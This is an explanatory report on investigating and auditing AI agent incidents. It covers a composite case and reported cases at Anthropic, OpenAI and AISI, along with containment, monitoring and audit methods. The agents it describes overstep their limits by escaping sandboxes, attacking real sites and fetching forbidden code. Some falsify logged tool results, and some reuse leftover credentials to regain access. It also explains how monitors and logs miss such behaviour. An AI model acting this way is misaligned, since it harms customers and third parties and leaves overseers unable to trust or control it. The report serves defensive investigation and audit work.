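Suppose the firm has adopted only some of the controls described so far. Its coding agent reads customers' tickets, releases its own fixes with a token that covers all 12 services, and installs libraries from a mirror connected to the internet.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The mirror's vendor publishes a fix for a flaw that lets callers reach the internet. The notice goes to a mailbox that nobody reads. |
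| 9 March | The firm switches the agent to a more capable model. Nobody reconsiders the decision to keep the mirror online. |
| 17 March | The agent tries to reach an outside site through the mirror and fails. The monitor raises an alert, and the engineer on call closes it as a routine package search. |
| 23 March, 22:40 | A customer reports that invoices will not export. The repair needs a library that the mirror does not hold. |
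| 24 March, 01:15 | Against its instructions, the agent uses the flaw in the mirror to fetch the library from an unfamiliar site. A criminal has tampered with that copy. |
| 24 March, 01:50 | The agent releases the repair to the invoicing service and then to three others with the same fault. |
| 25 March, 09:30 | An engineer notices unusual traffic and shuts the services down. The library has sent 3,200 customers' records to a stranger's server, 500 of them from the invoicing service. |

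The customer's ticket triggered the incident, but the useful questions are about the controls, because refusing tickets about invoices would not be a reasonable way to prevent a recurrence.

| Control | Would the harm have happened if it had held? | Owner | Earlier signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching the mirror | No, unless the agent found another route | Nobody | The vendor's notice, 22 days earlier |
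| The instruction to use only the mirror | No | The team that runs the agent | The attempt on 17 March |
| Response to the monitor's alert | Probably not | The engineer on call, who had no right to stop the agent | The alert itself |
| A way to give up on a ticket (missing) | Probably not | Nobody | Two earlier tickets that kept the agent busy all night |
| A token limited to one service | Yes, but to 500 customers | The platform team | The token's list of permissions |
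| Limits on outbound traffic from live services (missing) | No, although the tampered code would still have run | The operations team, which had never considered them | None |

The first row needs its qualification because agents adapt. When investigators ask whether repairing a part would have prevented a machine's failure, they can usually assume that nothing else would have changed. But an agent that finds one route closed may look for another, as OpenAI's agents did after the company rebuilt its package service. The firm should also ask what the agent would probably have done next, and it can test its answer by re-running the transcript in a simulation with the route closed.

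For this reason, a control is more valuable if it works whichever route the agent takes. Limits on outbound traffic from the live services would have stopped the records from leaving, no matter how the library got into those services.

An approval step for releases is harder to assess. An engineer who reviewed the patch in the morning would have seen a new library but might not have discovered that someone had tampered with it.

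The firm should patch the mirror on the first day, but the patch fixes only one flaw, and the next incident will probably involve a different one. It makes sense to rank the remaining changes by how much of the harm each would have prevented and whether it would also help after a different trigger.

1. The operations team allows live services to connect only to known destinations. This also protects against a tampered library that a human developer installs.
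2. The platform team replaces the token with one that covers only the service named in the ticket. This would have protected 2,700 of the 3,200 customers, or 84%.
3. The head of platform becomes the mirror's owner, receives the vendor's notices and confines the mirror to the registries it copies from.
4. The engineer on call gets the right to stop the agent. An alert about an attempt to leave the sandbox stays open until somebody has explained the attempt.
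5. The team that runs the agent adds a tested command for giving up and has the harness repeat the scope before each release.
6. The same team tries every new model on tickets that it cannot resolve within its limits, and sends the transcript of this incident to the model's developer.

The order depends on the firm. If its services had to contact websites that customers choose, limiting them to a short list of destinations would break them, so the token would come first. Changes to the agent's behaviour rank low here partly because the firm has little control over it. The developer can retrain the model and has many other customers, so it would have good reason to rank these changes much higher.

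### How Anthropic's account changed

Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It had identified three incidents by the next day and published its account on 30 July. Anthropic then considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which the model does not act as its developers intend.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The false statement in the models' prompts arguably made it reasonable for them to treat real systems as simulated. They worked only on their assigned task and used basic techniques. The newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real, which Anthropic cited as a reason for cautious optimism. Anthropic also listed operational checks that it and Irregular had missed, including live monitoring and a more thorough review of network logs.

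The July account covered the model's behaviour as well as operational problems. Anthropic already thought that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed about its environment, and planned more training in response.

In September, Anthropic identified two forms of misalignment after re-running the transcripts with altered evidence and studying activity inside the models. They were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. The company said it had been wrong to draw firm conclusions in July "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

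Some of the new evidence concerned Mythos 5, which had responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. When researchers questioned it afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The study of its internal activity only weakly suggested that its statements differed from its internal state.

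The hopeful sign from July, that the internal research model stopped its attack, also looked weaker after researchers re-ran the model from points in its transcript. It usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

The September account adds a cause without removing the first one, because Anthropic still maintained that isolation would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated, hidden evidence or pursued goals of their own, but it had not yet studied the January incident in the same depth.

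Irregular places more weight on the environment, attributing most of the problems to internet access controls. It does not believe that the attack on the real company shows anything notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. It argues that the site lacked common protections, so most leading models could break in easily. This explains why the attacks succeeded, but not why the models were willing to make them, which worried Anthropic in September.

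Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the model's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The behaviour appeared in some training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the behaviour on a separate test. This is evidence that the exercises help, but it does not establish that a lack of them caused the problem.

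The investigation found a gap that Anthropic could close at once. The company's tests before release had never included a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within scope, so nobody had seen how its models behaved in that situation. Anthropic has since added such an exercise.

### Containment first or behaviour first

People who put containment first can argue that a sealed environment would have prevented Anthropic's incidents whatever the models were inclined to do. A team can also check a connection in minutes, but nobody yet knows how to verify that a model will behave well in situations its testers did not foresee.

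Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, puts more weight on agents' behaviour. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. Cotra argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will try their hardest to find holes. OpenAI's tighter restrictions in July held for about a day, which supports this argument.

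| | Changes if containment comes first | Changes if behaviour comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Before a run | Test every route to the internet and remove unnecessary intermediaries | Test how the model responds when it cannot finish a task within its limits |
| During a run | Block forbidden actions and end the run after serious ones | State the scope clearly and give the agent a way to stop |
| After an incident | Close the route and check the partners' environments | Find out what in training encouraged the behaviour, then retrain or withhold the model |
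| Across the industry | Agree standards for isolating tests | Agree standards for models' conduct and allow time to develop them |

Cotra wants minimum standards that authorities enforce uniformly, and Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown in frontier development, partly to give alignment research time to catch up.

An organisation should improve containment first, because it can do so within days, and because a firm that only uses a model can do little about its training. A developer should also work on the model itself, because a better sandbox doesn't change how the model tends to behave, and customers will run the same model in sandboxes that are probably worse.

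But better model behaviour does not yet justify loosening containment. Anthropic's newer models still took harmful actions in about 30% of the company's simulated exercises. A developer would find it hard to prove that its models had improved enough to need less containment.

### What investigators cannot read off the record

A model's written reasoning is often the best available clue to why it acted, but it may omit or misstate what influenced the action. In July, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 too leniently because it accepted the model's reasoning at face value. Investigators can also judge a model too harshly. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool but disobeyed when that tool stopped working. The behavior looked like deliberate deception, but it disappeared when researchers added instructions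 about what to do if the tool failed.

In another case from the essay, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to improve an older model's mathematics. It often cheated by copying the answers to its practice questions into the prompt. It stopped when the harness made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, which suggests poor judgement more than a settled intention to cheat. Investigators should therefore re-run an incident under changed conditions before they decide on a motive, whether the first reading seems innocent or sinister.

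Logs can also be incomplete. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research estimate they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the week they studied. Most transcripts lacked small parts, often because a container had reset. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also made the logged result of a tool call differ from what had happened. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. So an agent's own log should not be the only record of what it did. The firm could compare it with logs from the mirror and the release system, provided the agent cannot write to those.

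This also qualifies a reassuring conclusion from METR's catalogue of 44 incidents, compiled before the July attack, that no agent had effectively erased evidence. METR scored each case on overreach and on deception, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The scores are useful for ranking controls because they indicate whether routine monitoring would have been enough.

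The catalogue is less useful for comparing companies. METR found 18 cases in its own evaluations, took 24 from public documents and received two anonymously from companies. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI post. Nearly half the catalogue comes from Anthropic's own disclosures, and a developer that published nothing could easily look better. METR also left out many cases of cheating that it considered less interesting.

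The quantity of evidence is another difficulty. METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, as well as the message board. They had AI analysts do much of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysts made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts had lied, but were not confident they would have detected it. Using models from different developers and having people read a random sample of complete transcripts would reduce this risk.

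Hindsight distorts human judgement too, because a warning stands out once people know what followed. In the composite incident, closing the alert of 17 March could have been reasonable at the time, even though it now looks like an obvious missed chance. If the monitor had raised 14 similar alerts that month and 13 came from harmless package searches, the engineer who closed the fourteenth did what colleagues had reasonably done with the others.

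A fair review would look at all 14 alerts and ask what rule could have picked out the important one using only what the engineer knew then. If no such rule exists, the firm can consider investigating every alert. At half an hour each, that would take seven hours a month, which seems worthwhile to find a flaw in the mirror a week early. With 1,400 alerts, it would take 700 hours, and the firm would need a better monitor first.

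### The terms of an independent investigation

A company that investigates itself has the best access to the evidence but also an obvious interest in the conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, and invited METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

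OpenAI planned for the METR and Redwood Research team to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. The three investigators interviewed nine researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimate would otherwise have cost about $400,000.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators could state the scope and terms of their work, and they reported that no other important information was missing except where they had noted it.

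The investigation's scope was narrow. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Although the formal period began on 26 June, nearly all the data came from that week. The agreement listed seven questions on matters such as the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. It excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The investigators also could not run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either.

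Critics argue that an inquiry on these terms was not truly independent. The agents had been using message boards since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, so the window left out the origin of the behaviour and some of its worst consequences. Without the main model, nobody could test what would have changed its actions. Critics also point out that the investigators depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident.

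The investigators disclosed most of these limits themselves. They say the return visits greatly improved their understanding, and that they could not have handled so much data in the time available without AI analysts. METR and Redwood Research still consider the exercise an excellent precedent, partly because OpenAI shared the models' unedited reasoning.

Their report provides good evidence about what the agents did during that week but much less about the causes, probably more because of its narrow scope than because of the redactions. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has no independent account of why OpenAI's staff let the evaluations continue.

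METR made a more ambitious proposal in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would establish what the agent did and whether it would have done worse in other circumstances, trace the behaviour to its origins in training, and judge whether the company's remedies address those origins.

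To find an incident's cause, METR wants investigators to be able to search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain the model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one sooner.

METR's agreement with Anthropic, which the company announced in September, comes closer to this proposal.

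| Access | OpenAI inquiry | Anthropic inquiry, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks, which the two sides can extend |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Models | No access to the main one | Access to the relevant models, under the plan described in July |

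Preparing for an outside inquiry can lead a company to check its own evidence again. In August, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR when it noticed a set that its first search had missed. These transcripts contained the January incident.

By early December, METR did not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents. It had published two other pieces of work on Anthropic, which show how much the terms of such work can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

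For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers had much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They could still publish their main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. Readers of that assessment therefore have to take more on trust than readers of the October review, even though the researchers knew more.

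Legislators also rely on such work. Painter (2026) told a subcommittee, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, that it was critical for policymakers to have reliable information about what AI systems have done. If a company sets the scope of an investigation after an incident, it can leave out the questions that would embarrass it most. Companies and investigators could instead agree in advance on standard terms that let investigators choose the period they examine and let the company redact only trade secrets, security details and personal data.

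The firm with the coding agent is unlikely to attract METR's attention, but it can apply the same principle. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should lead the review, decide how far back it goes, and collect the logs directly from the systems that hold them.

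## Audit: testing whether the controls work

An auditor can ask which controls fail and why before anyone has been harmed, much as an investigator does afterward. The auditor matches each claim about a control with evidence that could have shown the claim to be false.

Much of what people offer as evidence that a control works would be the same if the control had failed. Before Anthropic's incidents, the prompts stated that the models had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew otherwise. The prompts and the companies' beliefs would have been the same whether the connection was open or closed, even if they looked like separate confirmations. Trying to connect to the internet from the test machine would have given a different result in each case.

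A lack of complaints is weak evidence too. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Claims also have to be specific enough for a test to contradict them. The claim "from the agent's shell, no connection succeeds except to the package mirror" is false if any other connection succeeds. "The agent runs in a secure sandbox" is untestable because no particular result would contradict it.

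### Ranking the evidence

For a claim that a control works, the usual kinds of evidence run from weakest to strongest roughly as follows.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | What the organisation intends and who is responsible | It reads the same whether or not anyone follows it |
| Configuration file | Which settings the software is supposed to apply | The software may not apply them, or another service may provide a way round |
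| Live test | What happened when somebody tried the forbidden thing | Someone may change the system the next day |
| Continuous testing | Whether the result still holds after each change | The tests cover only what their designers thought of |
| Outside test | Whether people with different assumptions can find a weakness | It is infrequent, and depends on how much access the testers get |

A correct configuration file doesn't guarantee that a control is active. Claude Code, for example, may run commands without its sandbox even when the sandbox is turned on in the settings.

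The results of live tests go out of date as systems change. OpenAI observes that security gaps often come from human error, or from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. It recommends having AI agents continuously try to break an environment's most important security guarantees. It is also adding automated probers that regularly test its controls, and tripwires, which could include a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use.

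OpenAI later found from its records that an agent first wrote a file to the company's package service on 20 April 2026, 82 days before the breach of Hugging Face began. Regular tests of whether sandboxed code could write to that service might have revealed the problem before agents built a message board on it.

Outside testers are valuable mainly because they don't share the builders' assumptions. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test in which staff of METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents. In an earlier exercise at Anthropic, METR (2026) found several new vulnerabilities and compared its findings with the claims in one of the company's risk reports. None of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the report's major claims. Without such a comparison, readers cannot tell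 how serious the vulnerabilities are.

An outside review based only on documents is still document evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues could examine the reasoning in Anthropic's August risk report but could not check whether the company's controls worked. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers can now use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do.

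No single kind of evidence is enough to show that a complicated control works. OpenAI evaluates its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming.

### Auditing the coding agent

Suppose the firm asks an engineer from another team to audit the coding agent three months after the March incident. The auditor could work in this order.

1. List the agents and their credentials, starting from the systems that issue credentials and the model provider's usage records.
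2. Map what each agent can reach, including the services behind the ones it is allowed to use.
3. Test egress from inside the sandbox.
4. Attempt forbidden actions, using harmless markers.
5. Confirm that the resulting alerts reach someone who can act on them.
6. Time a shutdown.
7. Check whether any risk acceptance has expired.

The later steps depend on the earlier ones. The auditor uses the list to decide which sandboxes to test and the map to decide which routes to try, and the forbidden actions produce the alerts. Starting from the team's own list of agents would miss any agent the team had forgotten, though it would be easier.

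For the egress test, the auditor sets up a server outside the firm's network and tries to reach it from the agent's shell, both directly and through each service that the agent may use. The auditor should check the records at both ends, because the sandbox's log may show contact only with an approved intermediary. The auditor should also test a connection that should succeed, such as one to the package mirror. If that fails too, the whole sandbox may be offline, in which case the other failed connections are not evidence that its rules work.

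The auditor can test controls with harmless markers, which are stand-ins that do no damage if a control fails. The auditor can test the deployment token by creating an empty service outside the agent's scope and trying to release a blank page to it, and test the backups by trying to delete a dummy backup. The auditor can also put an unusual word in a test ticket to see whether customers' text reaches a session that can release code. The firm should authorise these tests in writing, and the auditor should remove the markers afterwards.

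The auditor should send the forbidden requests directly, using the agent's credentials, instead of asking the agent to make them. If the agent refuses, the auditor still doesn't know whether the credentials would have allowed the request. Testing the agent's behaviour is also useful, but it is a separate test.

The alert test works best at night or on a weekend, with only the security lead knowing the time. The auditor records when the monitor raised the alert, when a person opened it, and whether that person could tell from the alert what to do.

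These times can differ greatly. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report of an agent that reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have helped very little.

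At AISI, by contrast, staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. General security monitoring raised the alert after detecting unusual traffic. An audit that measured only the response would have rated AISI well and missed the larger problem, which was that the activity went undetected for about three days.

A shutdown test should continue until every process has stopped and every credential the agent held has been rejected. During OpenAI's July incident, agents running a different model found secrets that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. If a stopped agent's credentials still work, another agent may be able to find and use them.

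Documents are the right evidence for the last step. The auditor compares each risk acceptance with the firm's record of changes, looking for expiry dates that have passed and new models that should have triggered a review.

### Anthropic's requirements for its partners

Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that an outside company had built, so auditing only Anthropic's systems would not have been enough. In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

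By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection must stay outside the environment. Partners should verify this before every evaluation. Prompts must state the scope as instructions, and a live monitor given the scope should alert a person and end any run that violates it.

Partners should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, and the model runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The test is demanding because it uses the same model that the sandbox will have to contain. Partners would have to repeat it for the next model, because the result may not apply.

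The other check is that each challenge can be solved in principle, because agents that cannot finish a task often look for a way outside its scope. AISI is adding a similar check that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. A partner could check solvability by running a known solution from start to finish. This is harder for tests meant to find new abilities, because nobody may have a solution yet.

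A partner should keep checking that the target is available during the run, as well as before it, and pause the run if it is not. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and in another the model accidentally cut off its own access to the target. Both tasks might have passed a check at the start.

The simplest of these requirements, verifying isolation every time, is probably the most valuable, because it would have exposed the open connection in all four incidents. But a partner's commitment to verify is only a policy document. Anthropic would have stronger evidence if partners sent it the result of each connection test, with the time and the machine, before it gave them model access for that evaluation.

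### How much a clean result shows

If the firm runs its coding agent 300 times on test tickets and the agent never leaves its scope, the firm has a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the agent's failure rate. This is because, if the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. After n clean runs, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n.

If the failure rate per run were at the 1% bound and the agent ran every night, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%.

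The calculation also requires independent runs. If the firm used 30 tickets ten times each, and the agent handled each ticket the same way every time, the firm would have learnt about only 30 cases, and the upper bound would be nearly 10%.

Rare failures are much harder to find by watching the agent run than by testing the configuration directly, which takes one attempt from each type of machine. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, six bad runs in 141,006, testers would need to watch roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a bad one.

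The average rate also doesn't show how dangerous particular circumstances can be. In Anthropic's simulated exercise with no solution in scope, Mythos 5 misbehaved in roughly 80% of runs, so two runs would have a 96% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.2²). The newer models misbehaved in about 30% of runs, so the same chance would take nine runs (1 − 0.7⁹). A few runs in the right circumstances can therefore reveal more than thousands of ordinary ones, but it is hard to think of those circumstances beforehand.

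Good results for each layer of defence can also mislead, because a shared cause of failure matters more when the individual layers are strong. If three layers each fail 1% of the time, independently, all three fail together one time in a million. If a shared cause disables all three 0.5% of the time, the combination fails about half as often as a single layer. A fourth layer with the same weakness would add almost nothing, but making the shared cause ten times rarer would cut the system's failure rate nearly tenfold.

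OpenAI has concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. Its high-risk workloads now have two layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. An auditor can test for this independence by switching off one layer in a copy of the system and checking whether the other still blocks connections.

The auditor should also ask what the layers have in common, such as an administrator, a credential, a supporting service or an assumption. For example, a firm might generate the agent's prompt, the sandbox's network rules and the monitor's instructions from one list of permitted systems to keep them consistent, but a wrong entry would then affect all three. Somebody who did not write the list should check it, and the egress test should include a few destinations that the firm has permanently ruled out, even if the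 list permits them.

### Searching records of past runs

An organisation can also audit what its agents have already done. Anthropic has searched its past runs twice, and the two searches support different conclusions.

The first search, in July, used an AI agent to find and review transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude could have had internet access. It quickly established that three incidents had happened but could not rule out others. A fourth was not among the 141,006 runs it covered, so reviewing those runs more carefully would not have found it. Listing what exists, the first step of an audit, is as important for records as for agents.

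For the second search, Anthropic gathered about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, many non-cyber evaluations and training environments. It first screened them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million (about 1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is much stronger evidence that Anthropic has found its worst cases, but either stage could have missed one. The first stage could have discarded an incident that left none of the signs it looked for, and Claude could have misjudged a transcript in the second. The conclusion also covers only severe cases, so the milder actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed a month later, including the false police tip, were consistent with what it had said in September.

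Finding the four known incidents again is a weak check on the search, because four is a small sample and Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts would not help much either. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% contained one, but 0.1% of 472 million is still 472,000 transcripts.

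Planting synthetic incidents that the designers of the search have not seen would be more informative. If the search found all of 59 varied examples, the organisation could be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of similar incidents, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. This confidence does not extend to real incidents that differ from the examples, and a real incident may resemble none of them.

Other organisations have made similar searches. OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident, and AISI began auditing its earlier evaluations. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update.

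These searches all rely on accurate records. Rein argues that people should treat transcripts from a possibly adversarial agent as untrusted input, and that the systems that record and display them are critical to security. The firm's auditor can also test the records' accuracy by performing a known series of actions in the sandbox and checking that each appears correctly in a log that the agent cannot change.

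### Grading the coding agent

At the firm, the auditor rates a finding high if customers or outsiders could be harmed and no other tested control would prevent the harm. A finding is medium if another tested control would limit the harm. The results might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Finding | Severity | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shell can reach only the mirror, and the mirror only approved registries | Connection attempts to the auditor's server | Direct attempts failed, but the mirror fetched a test page from the server | High | Head of platform |
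| The deployment token covers one service and lasts ten minutes | Attempted release to a dummy service; reuse of the token | Wrong service refused, but the token still worked after 40 minutes | Medium | Platform team |
| Attempts to leave the sandbox page the engineer on call | A blocked connection at 03:00 on a Saturday | The page went to someone who had left the firm | High | Security lead |
| The engineer on call can stop the agent in ten minutes | Timed drill | The agent stopped in six minutes, but a test job it had started ran for 25 | Medium | Team that runs the agent |
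| The firm has accepted the risk of keeping the mirror online | Signed record and list of changes | The acceptance lapsed when the firm changed models | Medium | Head of platform |
| The agent cannot delete backups | Attempted deletion of a dummy backup; practice restoration | Deletion refused and data restored in 50 minutes | None | Operations team |

An auditor who read only policies and settings could have accepted the first four claims. The mirror's settings might list the right registries, and the rota might name an engineer for every night. The lapsed risk acceptance is the only problem the auditor would have found from documents alone.

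The findings also need grading together, because these two faults are worse in combination than either is alone. An agent that got out through the mirror on a Saturday night would have had internet access without anybody knowing. Correcting the page takes minutes and should come first, even though it leaves the mirror open. The firm could then take the mirror offline until the platform team has confined it.

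When a finding's owner reports a repair, the auditor should test it before the security lead closes the finding. After the outside test of OpenAI's monitoring, the company said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). For the mirror, the auditor would repeat the original connection attempt and then try variations, in case the team had blocked only the auditor's server.

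### What developers disclose, and whether audits reward paperwork

A customer who wants to audit a commercial agent often has little public information to start from. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only nine had public documentation of sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation. The index found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents, and 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. More of the agents, 20 of the 30, had a documented way to pause or stop them.

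The first version of the index covered 67 systems. Center for AI Policy's *New Analysis of AI Agents Highlights a Serious Lack of Safety Oversight* (2025) similarly concluded from it that the public had little information about how to prevent harmful behaviour by agents. The two versions used different criteria for choosing agents, so readers cannot tell from their numbers whether disclosure has improved. In University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that developers deploy agents faster than they evaluate their safety, and that this gap is widening.

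These surveys measure disclosure, not protection. Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments, so some agents may have undocumented sandboxes. Conversely, Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, yet its sandbox is off unless the user turns it on.

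The index also supports the common objection that audits reward paperwork. Staufer and colleagues found at least one documented compliance standard, such as ISO 27001, for 25 of the 30 agents. Far fewer had any public evidence of outside safety testing. A company can prepare for an audit by writing better policies, which is usually easier than rebuilding a sandbox, but its engineers then have less time to work on security.

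This objection is strong against audits that accept documents as proof that a control works, but weaker against live tests, because a well-written policy does not make a connection attempt fail. Anthropic's review of its training environments shows that an audit can also have practical consequences. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration. It reinstated the flagged environments only after they had been fixed, though some flawed environments still got through the review.

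Teams can game live tests too. A team that knows the date can tidy up beforehand, and one that expects to be judged on the findings may make fewer claims. The auditor should therefore choose the time and some of the tests without telling the team, and start from the harms the agent could cause as well as the team's claims. For example, if the agent can email customers and the team has made no claims about those emails, the auditor should report the omission as a finding.

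Management can treat an untested control as unknown instead of satisfactory, so that a team gains nothing by avoiding tests. It can also test the auditor. Before the next audit, the security lead could open a harmless connection in a copy of the coding agent's sandbox, tell nobody, and see whether the auditor reports it.
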